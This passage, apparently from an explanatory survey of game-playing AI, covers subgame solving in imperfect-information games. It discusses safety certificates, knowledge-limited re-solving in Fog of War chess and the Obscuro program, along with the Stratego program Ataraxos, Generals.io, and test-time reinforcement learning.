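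With six players, re-solving a Kuhn subgame with the standard gadget took a median of 170 minutes. The certificate took about 27 seconds, roughly as long as calculating the true effect on the whole game, so it saves little time in a game this small. It saves more when the subgame is a small part of the game. In a test where the rest of the game grew and the subgame did not, the certificate still took 2 milliseconds, while the exact calculation rose to 145 milliseconds.

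Li and Huang suggest adding the certificate to programs like Pluribus, but their theorem covers only subgames solved to the end of the game, and Pluribus stops at a depth limit. If an opponent's best reply beyond the limit is a strategy that the leaf values do not include, the certificate would underestimate the opponent's gain. Li and Huang call this the main open problem. Their tests also cover only small games, in which an exact best reply is easy to compute.

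### When nobody can list the public state

In Fog of War chess, or dark chess, a player sees only the squares their own pieces can move to, and wins by capturing the king. A player may consider a million positions possible. As in the earlier dice game, the public state also includes positions that the player has ruled out.

Zhang and Sandholm (2025), in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, calculate that this set can contain 10^18 positions in Fog of War chess. They show two very different positions, each after two moves by both sides, that are in the same set but are separated by nine steps of "I think that you think" reasoning. A program may not be able to tell efficiently whether two positions are in the same set.

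Knowledge-limited subgame solving leaves out the distant steps in the chain of what each player thinks the other might know. Zhang and Sandholm (2021), in *Subgame solving without common knowledge*, illustrate this chain with a game in which chance picks a number from 1 to 100. Player 1 learns half the number rounded down, and player 2 learns half of it rounded up. If player 1 learns 25, the number is 50 or 51. Player 2 can't tell 50 from 49 or 51 from 52, player 1 can't tell 49 from 48, and the chain continues until it covers all 100 numbers.

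The simplest version of the method solves only for 50 and 51 and assumes that player 1 follows the blueprint for every other number. Player 2's choice still depends on the outcomes at 49 and 52, so the solver adds their payoffs as fixed amounts. It discards the other 96 numbers.

### What the shortcut gives up

The program solves for its play at each information set as if its play at all the others were fixed. That assumption fails if it re-solves at every information set it reaches, because its play at the others then changes too.

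Suppose chance again picks a number from 1 to 100, but tells it only to player 1. The players then play matching pennies, in which player 2 wins 1 for a match and loses 1 otherwise. Player 1's blueprint is nearly optimal. It chooses heads 52% of the time whatever the number is, so player 2 can win 0.04 per game by always choosing heads. When player 1 re-solves for the number 17, the blueprint still has a slight excess of heads at the other 99 numbers, and the best correction at 17 alone is to always choose tails. The program would make the same correction at every other number, so player 1 would always play tails, which is the worst possible strategy because player 2 can then win 1 every time.

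Zhang and Sandholm prove three ways to limit the damage:

1. The program can add each new solution to its blueprint and use it only in later games. Exploitability then never rises, but the program has to store the solutions, and a solution doesn't help in the game for which the program computed it.
2. The program can pick in advance, at random, a set of information sets to re-solve, no two of which contain positions that the opponent might confuse. In the example, player 2 confuses all 100 numbers, so player 1 could re-solve in only one game in 100.
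3. If the blueprint is an exact equilibrium, the program can re-solve everywhere, and no equilibrium strategy of the opponent can beat the result. An opponent who wants to exploit it must play a strategy that is itself open to exploitation. This does not carry over to approximate equilibria, as the example shows.

Zhang and Sandholm also re-solved at every information set in ten small games without any of these protections. The blueprints were deliberately weak, with a quarter of play random. Exploitability fell in nine games, for example from 0.171 to 0.077 in a four-card Goofspiel and from 0.181 to 0.125 in Liar's dice, and rose only in the game with the chain of numbers. The harm that is possible in theory therefore seems rare in ordinary games, although they could measure this only in games small enough to solve outright.

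### Fog of War chess

The 2021 paper included a program for Fog of War chess that beat a simpler program by 59.5 to 40.5 but lost 9–1 to the highest-rated human. Its successor, Obscuro, introduced in the 2025 paper, keeps a list of all positions consistent with its observations, usually up to a million, and samples at most a few hundred of them for each move. It adds these to the tree left over from its previous move and discards positions that both players know to be impossible. Then it runs a variant of CFR+ while two other threads extend the tree where it seems worth exploring under the current strategies.

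Unlike the 2021 method, Obscuro also recomputes its own play in positions that it has ruled out but the opponent has not. In a 1,000-game match, Obscuro scored 58% against a version that kept the old play in those positions. Zhang and Sandholm say that neither method is always sound in theory, because the discarded positions can matter.

Obscuro departs from the theory in other ways too. At the end of its search, it scores positions with Stockfish, a chess engine that assumes both players see the whole board. Stockfish gives each position a single number, an approach that failed badly in doubled-scissors. Zhang and Sandholm argued in 2021 that this does less harm in Obscuro's game because the score depends mostly on which pieces are left, which both players know. Obscuro also plays the strategy from the last round of CFR instead of the average, and it randomizes among at most three moves.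 It scored 70% against a version without the three-move limit.

Obscuro scored 85% in 1,000 games against the 2021 program and won 97 of 100 games against human players of varying strength. It then beat the top-ranked player 16–4 over two days, which gave the human a night to study the first ten games. The match shows that a depth-limited solver using part of a public state can beat the top-ranked human on ordinary consumer hardware, but it involved only one opponent and does not measure exploitability. More thinking time helps, with diminishing returns. Doubling it from 1/16 to 1/8 of a second per move gave a score of 56%, while doubling it from 8 to 16 seconds gave 52%.

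### Other large games

Some of the strongest recent programs for games with hidden information don't solve subgames at all. One is Ataraxos, which plays Stratego, a game where the players' hidden pieces can have more than 10^33 arrangements. Ataraxos adjusts its strategy just once for the current move, yet it beat Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, with 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws. Niemeijer knew that it would not adapt to him and had three weeks to look for weaknesses. According to *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Ataraxos took about 1.3 seconds per move and cost a few thousand dollars to train. The same techniques also produced wins against three two-time world champions at a smaller version of Stratego.

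In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a network to play a real-time strategy game using only games against itself. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

*Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) describes a method that falls between these programs and the poker solvers. The program keeps training its network during play, on the current subgame only, and never lists all the subgame's positions. One network generates possible positions, and a small temporary network chooses whether the opponent stops or enters, so the program can learn from the gadget game without building it.

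Unlike CFR, the method also penalizes strategies that move away from the blueprint during training. This limits how far the solution can drift, even if the subgame contains only part of the public state. If the blueprint has exploitability ε, the penalty has weight η and no payoff exceeds 1, retraining on the whole game gives an exploitability of at most ε + √(4ε/η). With ε = 0.01 and η = 1, this limit is 0.21, so retraining could still make a good blueprint much worse. If the program retrains separately in each subgame, exploitability can exceed this limit.

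In small versions of Goofspiel, Leduc hold'em and Battleship, retraining improved weak blueprints, but with the strongest blueprints in Goofspiel and Leduc, the gadget version slightly increased exploitability, probably because of sampling noise and too little training time. In large games, the retrained programs did better than a single adjustment of the kind Ataraxos makes, and in Battleship they won more than 80% of their games against opponents that did not search. These opponents were the same kind of network with different random starting points, not Ataraxos. Unsafe re-solving often beat the gadget in these matches, and the knowledge-limited version appeared to get worse with more computing time.
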